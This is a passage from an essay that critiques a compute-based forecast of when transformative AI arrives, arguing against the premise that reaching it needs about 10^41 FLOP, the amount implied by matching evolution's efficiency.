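Even this small increase may be too much to expect. Companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology, so faster growth would come some time after the training run that made it possible. Her definition is also based on the growth AI would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable, so a model could qualify before the economic statistics showed any change.

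The defence also fails to justify the reasoning that produced the number. The anchor's premise is that human methods are only as efficient as natural selection, and this should also hold for abilities short of transformative AI. But in strategy games, programming and mathematics, models have needed over ten orders of magnitude less computation than this premise implies, partly because gradient descent gets more information from each test and partly because people supplied the data.

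Anyone who still expects transformative AI to take about 10^41 FLOP has to explain why this advantage would almost disappear for the abilities AI still lacks. The most plausible candidate is learning an unfamiliar job over many months with little feedback, because people do it well and little of how they do it is written down. But a developer would add that ability to a model that already has many others, whereas evolution started with a few dozen nerve cells.
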